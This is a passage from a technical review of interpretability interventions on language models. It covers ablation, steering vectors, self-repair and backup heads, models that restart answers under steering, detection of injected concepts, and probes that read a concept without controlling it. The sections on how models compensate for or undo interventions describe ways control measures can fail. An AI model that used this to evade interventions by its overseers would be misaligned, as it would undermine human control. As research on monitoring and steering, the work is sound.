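(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.25

The measured error for red rose from 0.00 to 0.28, while the errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00. If a researcher runs the same removal on this network and the error for red doesn't change, the procedure is at fault.

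Even when a concept's location is known, an intervention can affect more than its target. When Fraser and Wielopolski switched off the whole first axis by setting its weights to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red and probably lay at the other end of the axis. Removal had spared cyan because it acted only on codes that pointed towards red. They also trained a second network to keep other colours off the axis. Switching off the axis in that network raised the error for red by 0.34 and did not change the error for the other six colours.

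These figures come from the most selective network in each set of 60, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The networks are also tiny and are not language models. Fraser and Wielopolski have not tested the method on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and they say information might bypass the fixed location through the residual stream. Their networks are therefore useful for checking the code and the measurements, but not for testing whether the same intervention works in a particular language model.

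As a positive control, the researcher needs a concept in the same model that is known to move. Liu's medical study included such a control. In Llama-3.3-70B, the clarifying questions could serve as the control, since removing one direction reduced them by 24 percentage points in one test and 36 in the other. However, a procedure that detects a shift of 36 points might still miss one of 5 points. If 5 points is the smallest shift that matters, the researcher can weaken the positive control, for instance by removing only part of the direction, until it shifts the behaviour by about that much. Fifty prompts would be too few for this, because 5 points would be only two or three answers.

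### What each pattern of results permits

The table uses the verdicts "moved" and "bounded" as defined earlier. If a result is undecided, the researcher needs more data before using it. A dash means the reading does not depend on that check.

| Concept direction | Matched random directions | Coherence and unrelated tasks | Positive control | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Bounded | Intact | — | The concept moved, and the choice of direction mattered. |
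| Moved | Moved about as much | Intact | — | The outcome is easy to disturb, and the shift is not evidence about this direction. |
| Moved | — | Damaged | — | Damage may explain the shift. A weaker or more selective intervention is needed. |
| Bounded | Bounded | Intact | Moved | The concept resisted this intervention at the layers, positions and strengths tested. |
| Bounded | Moved | Intact | Moved | The outcome can change, so the estimated direction may be wrong. |
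| Bounded | — | Damaged | Moved | The measure may be mistaking broken text for the concept. |
| Bounded | Bounded | Intact | Not moved | The procedure may be faulty or too weak, so the result doesn't show resistance. |

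## When the model undoes the intervention

A counter-intervention can work at the layer where the researcher applies it and still leave the behaviour unchanged, because the model compensates for it later. Sometimes later layers compensate within one forward pass (the single run through all the layers that produces the next token), before the model has written anything. In other cases, the model writes text that shows the effect of the intervention, then returns to its earlier course some sentences later. A measurement that detects one kind of recovery can easily miss the other.

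### Direct and total effects

Researchers detect compensation within a forward pass by measuring the same ablation in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between them:

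self-repair = total effect − direct effect

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. Ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 because later components compensate for the other 0.3. A researcher who measured only the total effect would credit the head with less than half of what it contributes in the intact model.

Comparing total and direct effects is most useful for components close to the output. An early layer affects the answer mainly through later layers, so it can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. That gap results from ordinary processing and isn't evidence of repair.

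### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that help write "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads took over as backups, contributing more than they had before. This differs from the earlier example, in which the two redundant cooking heads contributed the same amount before and after an ablation.

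Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, in the same model, the correct name's logit normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57, and ablating the three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Ablating the eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player plays. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less harm than the layer's direct effect suggested, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers.

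In the examples studied closely, one later attention layer increased its contribution to the correct word after the ablation. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the word the model is about to produce, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in compensation.

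Wang's group suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favour networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text rather than selected prompts, ablating individual attention heads in several families of models. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the model's training data. Subsequent components partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the prediction improved.

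Some of this repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final activation by a number S that is proportional to its length, an operation called LayerNorm. Ablating a head tends to shorten the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

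If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the total effect is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero can change the activation's length a lot, so they suggest either holding the scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

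Late neurons that oppose a prediction account for another part of the repair. Suppose a head adds x to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons often produced much of this repair, but which neurons these were varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

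### Whether repair is a reaction

Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain self-repair, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that one can. They say the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated part, and the ablation merely releases that opposition.

They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. They varied the core's signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). At each step they measured how much a later unit, such as a single neuron, supported the right answer. The relation was close to a straight line:

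contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the core drives it. If γ is negative, the unit works against the core. Suppose own is 3 and γ is −3. The unit contributes 0 in the intact model, 3 when λ is 0 and 6 when λ is −1. It looks like an inactive backup that switches on after an ablation, but the same rule gives all three values. If a unit really switched on, its contribution would stay flat at first as λ fell, then rise.

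Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-related heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases tested. But the main experiments cover one task at one token, and 13 of the 81 units didn't clearly follow the rule.

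A unit with own = 3 and γ = −3 would fit both that description and Gong and colleagues' description of backups as dormant, although the two sound like opposites. Their method is useful under either description. They measure the effect of ablating each head, first in the intact model and again after ablating the primary heads, then rank the other heads by how much their effect has grown. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the primary heads in particular.

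When a removal seems to do nothing, a researcher testing resistance can follow the same steps, then hold the newly important heads at the outputs they had before the removal. This blocks any extra contribution from those heads while keeping their ordinary one. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, and the margin for the correct name fell sharply. If a behaviour survives the removal alone but not the removal plus this freeze, the heads were compensating for the removal. A larger set of interventions may then be able to move the concept.

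A result for one version of a model may not hold after further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports, as an initial finding, that self-repair of one name-mover head increased as the model was fine-tuned on the name task.

### Added vectors that fade

Later layers can also reduce the effect of an added vector. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) compared activations with and without an injected vector at each layer after the injection. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations returned towards 1, and their difference along the injected direction shrank roughly exponentially.

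The second measurement is better evidence, since cosine similarity can recover just because the residual stream gets longer. If an activation has length 10 and the researcher adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the similarity drops to 0.89. If the activation later grows to length 40 and the added vector doesn't change, the similarity rises to 0.99. But a shrinking difference along the injected direction means that later components have written in the opposite direction.

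A probe can also track how a model undoes an intervention. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over many steps, and steered a quantity that a probe reads as the model's position in time. After steering at layer 6, the probe's reading drifted back until it was almost indistinguishable from the unsteered reading in the final layers, though steering towards an extreme value left a lasting difference. This drift is another reason weak steering at an early layer may fail.

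Later layers damp some directions more than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activations at an early layer towards various directions and measured the change near the end of the model. In six models, small turns had little effect, but directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, escaped this damping at smaller turns than mixtures of two concepts did. They summarise this difference with an exponent p, which is 2 if the model treats mixtures and single concepts alike. It was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions.

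This suggests that a poorly estimated direction, which mixes the concept with others, may fade more than an accurate one, but the difference is small. For two equally sensitive concepts, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push along either concept alone, which is only about 5% more when p is 2.3. This kind of damping is unlikely to explain why an intervention failed completely.

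### A model that restarts its answer

The second kind of recovery appears in the text the model generates. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. The steering directions came from sparse-autoencoder features. They excluded features that were naturally active for the question or too abstract for a change of topic to be obvious.

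Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored each attempt out of 100 for answering the question and avoiding the unrelated topic. It counted a new attempt whenever the model explicitly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". Unsteered answers averaged about 90. Features differ in how strongly they steer, so the researchers adjusted the strength for each one separately until the model's first attempts averaged 30.

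Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while it answered the question about probability. It first explained how to calculate probability by standing or sitting, which scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. For every other model, the last attempt was better in less than 1% of steered answers. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from Wikipedia article titles instead of autoencoder features gave a rate of 3.6%, so the result did not depend on using those features.

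McKenzie and colleagues could raise or lower these rates. They added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. In another experiment, they switched off 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or a different one.

| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
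|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Self-monitoring instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 selected features off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features off, matched for activity | 7.9% | 4.2% |

In every row, about half of the restarts led to a better answer, so the instruction and the ablation mainly changed how often the model tried again. Similarly, training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but did not raise the success rate.

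The random-feature control suggests that the 26 features have a specific role, but most restarts still happened without them. On 20 new questions, successful recoveries fell from 12 to 9 in samples of about 240 answers, too few to show much on their own. The features also aren't a simple detector of off-topic text. About half were no more active in off-topic text than on-topic text, and switching off either the more active or the less active ones reduced recovery on the new questions.

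### Text or activations

A restart could mean that the model detects the disturbance in its activations, or that it responds to the odd text it has just produced as it would to a mistake in any text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

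The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. Activations may still play a part when steering is on, but they aren't needed to explain the restart itself.

After the restart, the model stays on topic even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. Recent on-topic text may keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 successful recoveries, using a simpler score for relevance. Steered text with no on-topic opening scored 8.7. When they supplied an on-topic opening the same length as the corrected passage, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5. The supplied opening accounts for about 22 of the 46 points between the lowest and highest scores, or roughly half.

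The remaining half may reflect some internal resistance to the steering. But as McKenzie and colleagues note, the model's own wording may also be a better guide than a generic on-topic passage. Selection could also explain some of the gap. An answer counts as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the text that scored 54.5 came from cases already known to have gone well. The continuations in the other two conditions did not have to pass that test.

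Separate evidence suggests that a model can sometimes detect a disturbance before it affects the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected concept vectors into Anthropic's Claude models after telling them this might happen, and asked whether they noticed anything. In one trial, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

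Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. The models were answering a direct question about their own state. No one has tested whether such detection ever leads a model to correct itself unprompted, and McKenzie and colleagues studied different models from Lindsey's.

### What the recovery rate supports

A model can sometimes return to its task while an intervention is still running, but at a rate of 3.8%, explicit recovery would rarely turn a large average shift into a bounded one. The 14.8% rate reached with a self-monitoring instruction could matter more, so a test has to use the same system prompt as the deployed model.

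The true rate of recovery may be higher, because the measure counts only restarts that the model states explicitly. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it was unreliable. Answers that it rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery received an average of 3.3 from a human, and some had never gone off-topic.

It is also unclear why Llama-3.3-70B differed from the other models. It was the largest, but the models also differed in architecture and training. The researchers steered it 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the others, which left more layers that could counteract the steering. They chose that layer partly because it gave more interpretable recoveries. To test the effect of scale fairly, researchers would need to steer several sizes of one model family at the same relative depth. McKenzie and colleagues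 acknowledge on their project page that they did not test steering towards harmful content, where resistance would matter most for safety.

### The forecast that steering will lose force

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that adding a single vector will soon stop being a reliable way to control models. It argues that a useful push has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover and weak enough that the model still works. If better models recover from stronger pushes, the range of useful strengths narrows and may eventually disappear.

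The post supports this with a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. The experiment used the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" to steer the models towards calling a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. It measured damage by testing the models on five short coding problems. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code, but the largest became incoherent before it gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of steering strengths that changed the answer without this damage also narrowed as model size increased.

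This is a reason to test larger models, but weak evidence for the forecast. The experiment used only three questions and one simple method, and it tested false facts, which may be unusually hard to induce. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, over more layers, which would make a simple vector less effective even if the model doesn't recover. A commenter reported that a different method, which acts on the model's weights, showed no clear limit across Gemma 3 models up to 12 billion parameters.

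McKenzie and colleagues do not fill the gap. They cite earlier work in which steering became less effective in larger Llama 2 models, which fits the forecast, but only one model in their own study had a substantial recovery rate, and their results show no trend that could be extended to newer models. Even that model failed to recover in the great majority of its answers. The forecast may be right for single vectors, but that would not show how well other interventions work.

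### Measuring recovery over time

A single score for a whole answer can hide a concept's return later in the answer. In an invented example, a model mentions recipes throughout 80% of its answers, and a researcher then steers it against cooking at every token. The table shows the percentage of answers that mention recipes in each part.

| Tokens | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
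| No counter-intervention | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Steering against cooking | 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Averaged over the four parts, the reduction is 42.5 points, so the concept counts as moved. But by the last part the reduction is 10 points, and the model has recovered (70 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 86%, of the initial shift. The researcher should score the parts separately, without telling the judge the order of the parts or the condition they come from. The test then doesn't depend on the model saying that it is restarting, or on a judge recognising a gradual restart. As with accuracy, the researcher should follow individual answers as well as averages.

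The counter-intervention has to stay on until the model finishes generating. If the researcher applies it only to the prompt and the concept returns later, that may just show that the counter-intervention's effect wore off. When the concept returns, the researcher can have the model continue the text written up to that point, once with the counter-intervention on and once with it off, then do the same with an opening of equal length about another topic. Comparing the four continuations separates the influence of the text from that of the intervention.

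The first generated token helps isolate compensation between layers, because the model has not yet written any text to react to. At that token, the researcher can record the concept's reading after every later layer and the next-word probabilities, both with and without the intervention. If the reading returns to normal before the final layer, the model has compensated within the pass. If the reading and the probabilities stay shifted at the first token but recipes return 200 tokens later, the recovery depends on what happened during writing. An intervention that holds for 400 tokens may still fail in a longer answer, so the test should run as long as the answers the model will give in use.

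## What to conclude when every intervention fails

A researcher may fix a threshold, try every planned intervention, run the controls, check for recovery, and still find no useful shift. Liu's study of medical overthinking comes close to this, with a probe that detects the concept, a long list of interventions, a threshold set in advance, a positive control and a second model. Even so, it supports a narrower conclusion than "steering can't correct these errors", and several explanations of the failure remain open.

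### A probe for overthinking

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each to find cases of overthinking, which are long wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right. These cases made up about 31% of all wrong answers. "Overthinking" here refers only to this pattern in the model's answers, not to the mechanism behind it.

According to the body of the paper, the probe's plain accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. The abstract calls this figure the balanced accuracy. The actual balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 62.3%, because the probe recognised 90% of the other failures but only 34% of the overthinking ones it was meant to find. A second probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, did better and reached 81.5% at layer 17.

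### Twenty-nine ways of steering

Liu then tried to correct the errors by steering the model on up to 1,273 new questions. He set the threshold at 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, half of what he considered the smallest clinically important difference. At a typical steering strength, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation.

| Steering vector | Configurations | Change in accuracy (points) | Significantly worse |
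|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 3 | −12.1 to +0.2 | 1 |
| Probe weights | 9 | −3.8 to +1.5 | 2 |
| Difference of means, three or five layers | 2 | −1.6 to +0.2 | 0 |
| Difference of means at the end of the prompt | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 | 0 |
| Vector restricted to one to five directions | 11 | −6.2 to +1.8 | 4 |

None of the 29 configurations significantly improved accuracy, and seven significantly reduced it, although the abstract describes all 29 as having an effect of about zero. The largest loss, 12.1 points, came from steering the model on every question along the component shared by the directions for different failures.

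Whether the other results are bounded depends on their intervals. One difference-of-means configuration changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to 2.0, so it is bounded. One restricted vector raised accuracy by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.4. That corresponds to a 90% interval of roughly −0.4 to 4.0, which includes 2.5, so this result is undecided. The shares of answers that steering corrected and spoiled imply that at least four more configurations are undecided. Nothing in the set clearly worked, but overthinking doesn't count as immovable relative to the set because these results are undecided.

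Liu acknowledges that each equivalence test had a power of only about 20%, so most would have been inconclusive even if steering had no effect. He argues that the results are decisive together, because 29 results near zero would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ if the true effect were 2.5 points or more. But this calculation treats the tests as independent, which they aren't. It also assumes that every configuration has the same effect, so it doesn't address the more important possibility that only one of them works.

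The replications also produced no significant improvement in accuracy, but they are not conclusive. In Qwen2.5-7B, nine configurations changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points, none of them significantly. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, steering chosen to match the type of failure changed accuracy by 0.0 points, while steering along the shared component lowered it by 7.0 points and steering at several layers lowered it by 6.7. That test used only 300 questions, so a measured change of zero is compatible with a true change of several points.

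### How much the positive control covers

To check the procedure, Liu used the same code to steer the model towards and away from refusing requests. Without steering, the model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests. Steering towards refusal raised this to 9 in the best setting, while steering towards compliance left it about the same. Seven requests produced more refusals under steering towards refusal than under steering towards compliance, and none produced fewer. If the direction made no difference, the chance that all seven would differ this way is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008.

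The refusal control shows that the code changes the model's behaviour in the intended direction. But it used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, whereas the medical experiments used layers 11 to 19 and strengths of 0.5 to 3. Refusal is also a simpler target, since the first few words of a response can determine whether the model refuses, while a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls the control a lower bound for this reason.

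A second control was closer to the medical task. Liu steered towards truthfulness on 417 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The study therefore has no case in which adding a fixed vector significantly improved multiple-choice accuracy. The errors are correctable, since taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, though this used ten times the compute.

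### Removing the direction

Liu also removed the overthinking direction at layer 16. This corrected 131 answers but made 177 others wrong, a net loss of 3.6 points (p = 0.010). Liu calls the method LEACE in the abstract but says in a footnote that it simply removed the difference-of-means direction. Real LEACE, which accounts for how the coordinates vary together, remains untested here. A variant that partly accounts for this lost 2.1 points, which was not significant.

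Liu compared removing the overthinking direction with removing ten random directions, one at a time, on 300 questions. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing a random direction changed it by +0.3 points on average, with a range from −2.0 to +3.3. Removing the overthinking direction did more harm than any of the ten random removals, but a direction no different from random would rank last of eleven 9% of the time. As in Jalal-Kamali's tests, the random removals may also have been much milder, because Liu didn't match the amounts removed.

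Chance may have inflated the loss on the full test set, because the unsteered model scored about 67.1% in that run, near the top of its 64.0% to 67.4% range across runs. Direction-specific damage is plausible, but 3.6 points is an uncertain estimate of its size.

The effect of removal on the probe also needs careful interpretation. Removing three directions badly hurt the probe that sorted the failures, but only when Liu fitted and tested the directions on the same data. Removal then makes the classes' average activations equal in that sample, which erases chance differences between the classes along with real ones.

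Removing a concept can even push a classifier's accuracy below chance. Suppose that after removal the two texts in class A have readings of 1 and −1, and the two in class B have readings of 2 and −2, so both averages are zero. A researcher holds out one text at a time and assigns it to the class with the nearer average among the remaining texts. Without the text at 1, class A's average is −1 and class B's is 0, so that text is assigned to class B. The classifier gets the other three texts wrong for the same reason. This may be why the accuracy of Liu's classifier fell to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

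On new data, the averages no longer match exactly, and the classifier can use the difference. It did almost as well as before, so the removal had not erased the failure types from the activations. The large drop in the original sample is therefore not evidence that the three directions contained everything the classifier needed.

### An agent that follows its written reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares editing a model's activations with editing its text. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. At each step it wrote its reasoning and then chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers could interrupt the reasoning at any point and force a choice.

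The researchers found that the activations of the last 12 or so reasoning tokens predicted how settled the model was on a move, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The length of the reasoning alone predicted it with a correlation of 0.64. They then tried to change the move itself.

| Intervention | Model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
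| Adding a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few directions with their values from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing the whole activations of those tokens at one layer | 20.8% |
| Replacing the reasoning text with 90% of the text from another decision | 68.9% |
| Adding a sentence that calls the second-choice move correct | 62.5% to 100% |

The added sentence worked least often when the model already gave its move a probability of at least 95%, as expected from the earlier account of responsiveness. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

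The move can clearly be changed, but comparing new reasoning text with activation edits favours the text. New reasoning alters the activations of hundreds of tokens at every layer, whereas the edits changed at most 12 tokens at one layer and left the earlier reasoning available to later layers. The readout also detected how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. The edits' failure to control the move is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between what can be read and what can be changed than it would be if they had targeted the quantity the readout detected.

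Okcu and colleagues had no positive control for steering because they knew of no direction that reliably steers this model. The 3.6% result could mean that the model's choice resists steering, but it could also come from a poor direction, steering that was too weak, or a bug in the code. Replacing whole activations shows that edits at this site can affect the model, but it doesn't test the added vector. Zeng and colleagues steered 18 traits in gpt-oss-20b, by their definition of steering, so a suitable control probably exists.

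A positive control helps only if its effect is large enough. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes unrealized gains and losses from realized ones. People take different risks in the two situations. A direction at layer 18 separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones, but steering along it left the median wager and the median risk rating unchanged at every strength.

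In a control test, the model had to label each scenario as paper or realised. Without steering, it was right only 52% of the time. Steering raised the share labelled "realised" only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Some prompts also contained the instruction twice by mistake. If steering barely changes how the model labels scenarios, its failure to change wagers shows little about whether the model uses the concept when it takes risks.

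### Tests that separate four explanations

When a probe can read a concept and well-controlled interventions can't change the behaviour, there are at least four possible reasons. Each predicts a different result in some further test.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use what the probe reads | Remove the concept at every layer until new probes fail | Behaviour and other abilities stay the same |
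| The concept shares directions with the task | Push both ways along the direction, with controls of matched size | The task suffers both ways, more than under the controls |
| The edit is in the wrong place | Repeat the edit at other layers and tokens | The behaviour moves at some of them |
| The encoding is not linear | Compare linear and nonlinear probes on new data, then the matching edits | Nonlinear probes read the concept much better, and only nonlinear edits move it |

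More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, the model may not use some of a concept's directions, and the concept may share the rest with the task.

### Features that the probe reads and the model barely uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a truth probe captures but the model doesn't use. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its activations at layer 20 into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to each one. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

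They then switched off features that ranked high on both lists, an equal number that ranked high only for the probe, and an equal number of random ones. Switching off the features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they switched off, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for the random ones. But the probe's reading shifted more when they switched off the probe-only features (24%) than the ones on both lists (5%). Every answer was still a valid "true" or "false".

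A researcher who checked only the probe would therefore have chosen the less effective intervention. But the probe-only features still had a larger effect than random ones, and on questions not used for the ranking the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses some of the information the probe detects. The study supports the first explanation only for particular features in one model at one layer, not for the truth direction as a whole.

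The model also seems to use Liu's overthinking direction, since removing it lowered accuracy. But the removal experiment's controls were unmatched, which weakens this evidence.

### Directions shared with the task

Liu favours the explanation that overthinking is entangled with the computation that produces correct answers. He averaged the directions for the three kinds of failure to get a common axis, then measured how much of each direction lay outside it. The part outside made up 12% of the squared length for overthinking, compared with 99.9% for refusal. He suggests that directions with a large separate part may be easier to steer, but stresses that two cases can't establish this.

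The refusal figure is less informative than it looks. Liu built the common axis from the failure directions alone, and in 4,096 dimensions almost any unrelated direction is nearly perpendicular to it. A random direction would score about 99.98%, even though nobody would expect it to steer well. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's score fell to 85% and the score for overthinking rose to 34%.

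The model's behaviour is better evidence. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, and the model shifted towards one of the five answer letters, choosing it 33% to 52% of the time. This pattern suggests a general disturbance, which would be expected if steering also disrupted the model's reasoning. Liu points out that the results are equally consistent with the direction being a necessary part of correct reasoning.

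A wrong sign could also explain some of the harm. Liu's listed configurations use only positive strengths, which should push activations towards those of correct answers. If some of his vectors were inverted, like those of Torop and colleagues, negative strengths would improve accuracy, whereas if the direction is entangled with the task, strengths of either sign should do harm.

### Edits in the wrong place

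The overthinking signal seems to develop while the model writes. A probe's balanced accuracy was 54.4% at the end of the prompt and 62.3% at the end of the answer. Liu compares 54.4% with 71.6%, which overstates the difference because the second figure is plain accuracy. He took most of his vectors from finished answers but added them from the first word onwards, before there was much overthinking to correct.

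Liu tried two ways of timing the steering. Steering only during the first half of the answer lowered accuracy by 11 points, and steering only during the second half lowered it by 7. He also tried steering only when a probe predicted that the answer was going wrong. None of these versions significantly improved accuracy on 300 questions. However, Liu had trained the probe on finished answers, and with the usual cut-off it flagged 93% of the tokens. The steering was therefore on almost all the time, so better-timed steering might still work.

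The grid-world results fit this explanation more closely. Replacing the activations of a dozen tokens redirected about a fifth of the moves, while replacing the reasoning text redirected over two thirds. Okcu and colleagues could extend the activation swap to more tokens and layers. If its success rate rose towards the rate for replacing the text, the original edits were too narrow.

### A nonlinear edit that partly worked

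Nonlinear probes gave Liu almost no advantage. A small neural network classified the failures slightly worse than a linear probe did, so nothing suggests that the linear probe missed much. However, a nonlinear edit raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. For this edit, Liu trained a small network to move overthinking activations at layer 16 towards the average for correct answers, computing a separate correction for each activation.

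The 90% interval from those counts runs from about 0.8 to 4.8 points, so the improvement is probably real, but it is undecided by Liu's own threshold. The improvement also partly makes up for the weakness of his positive control, because it shows that an edit at layer 16 can raise accuracy on this task.

A concept can lie along a single direction and still need a different edit in each case, as Braun's results on unreliable steering also suggest, so the result doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear. Some theorems show that no linear edit can work on certain concepts, but Liu's data can be explained without so strong a claim. A useful comparison would be an edit that stays on the overthinking direction and varies only its strength from one activation to the next. If this edit did as well as the network, the original edits failed because their strength was fixed.

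### Steering where a readout finds nothing

Steering can also change a concept that a readout fails to detect. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. The steering vector for each task was the difference between the average activations for prompts with and without worked examples. Nadaf's readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict from that layer.

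A task counted as steerable if steering gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and as readable if the right answer was among the lens's top ten words more than 10% of the time.

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 58 | 3 |
| Not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find tasks that were readable but not steerable, and instead found more that were steerable but not readable. In the most striking case, steering the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4 produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the lens decoded it for at most 5.6% of questions at any layer.

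These ten cases depend heavily on the readout. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, so a low score may only mean that the model wasn't yet doing the task. The scoring also differed. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens was scored on the answer's first token.

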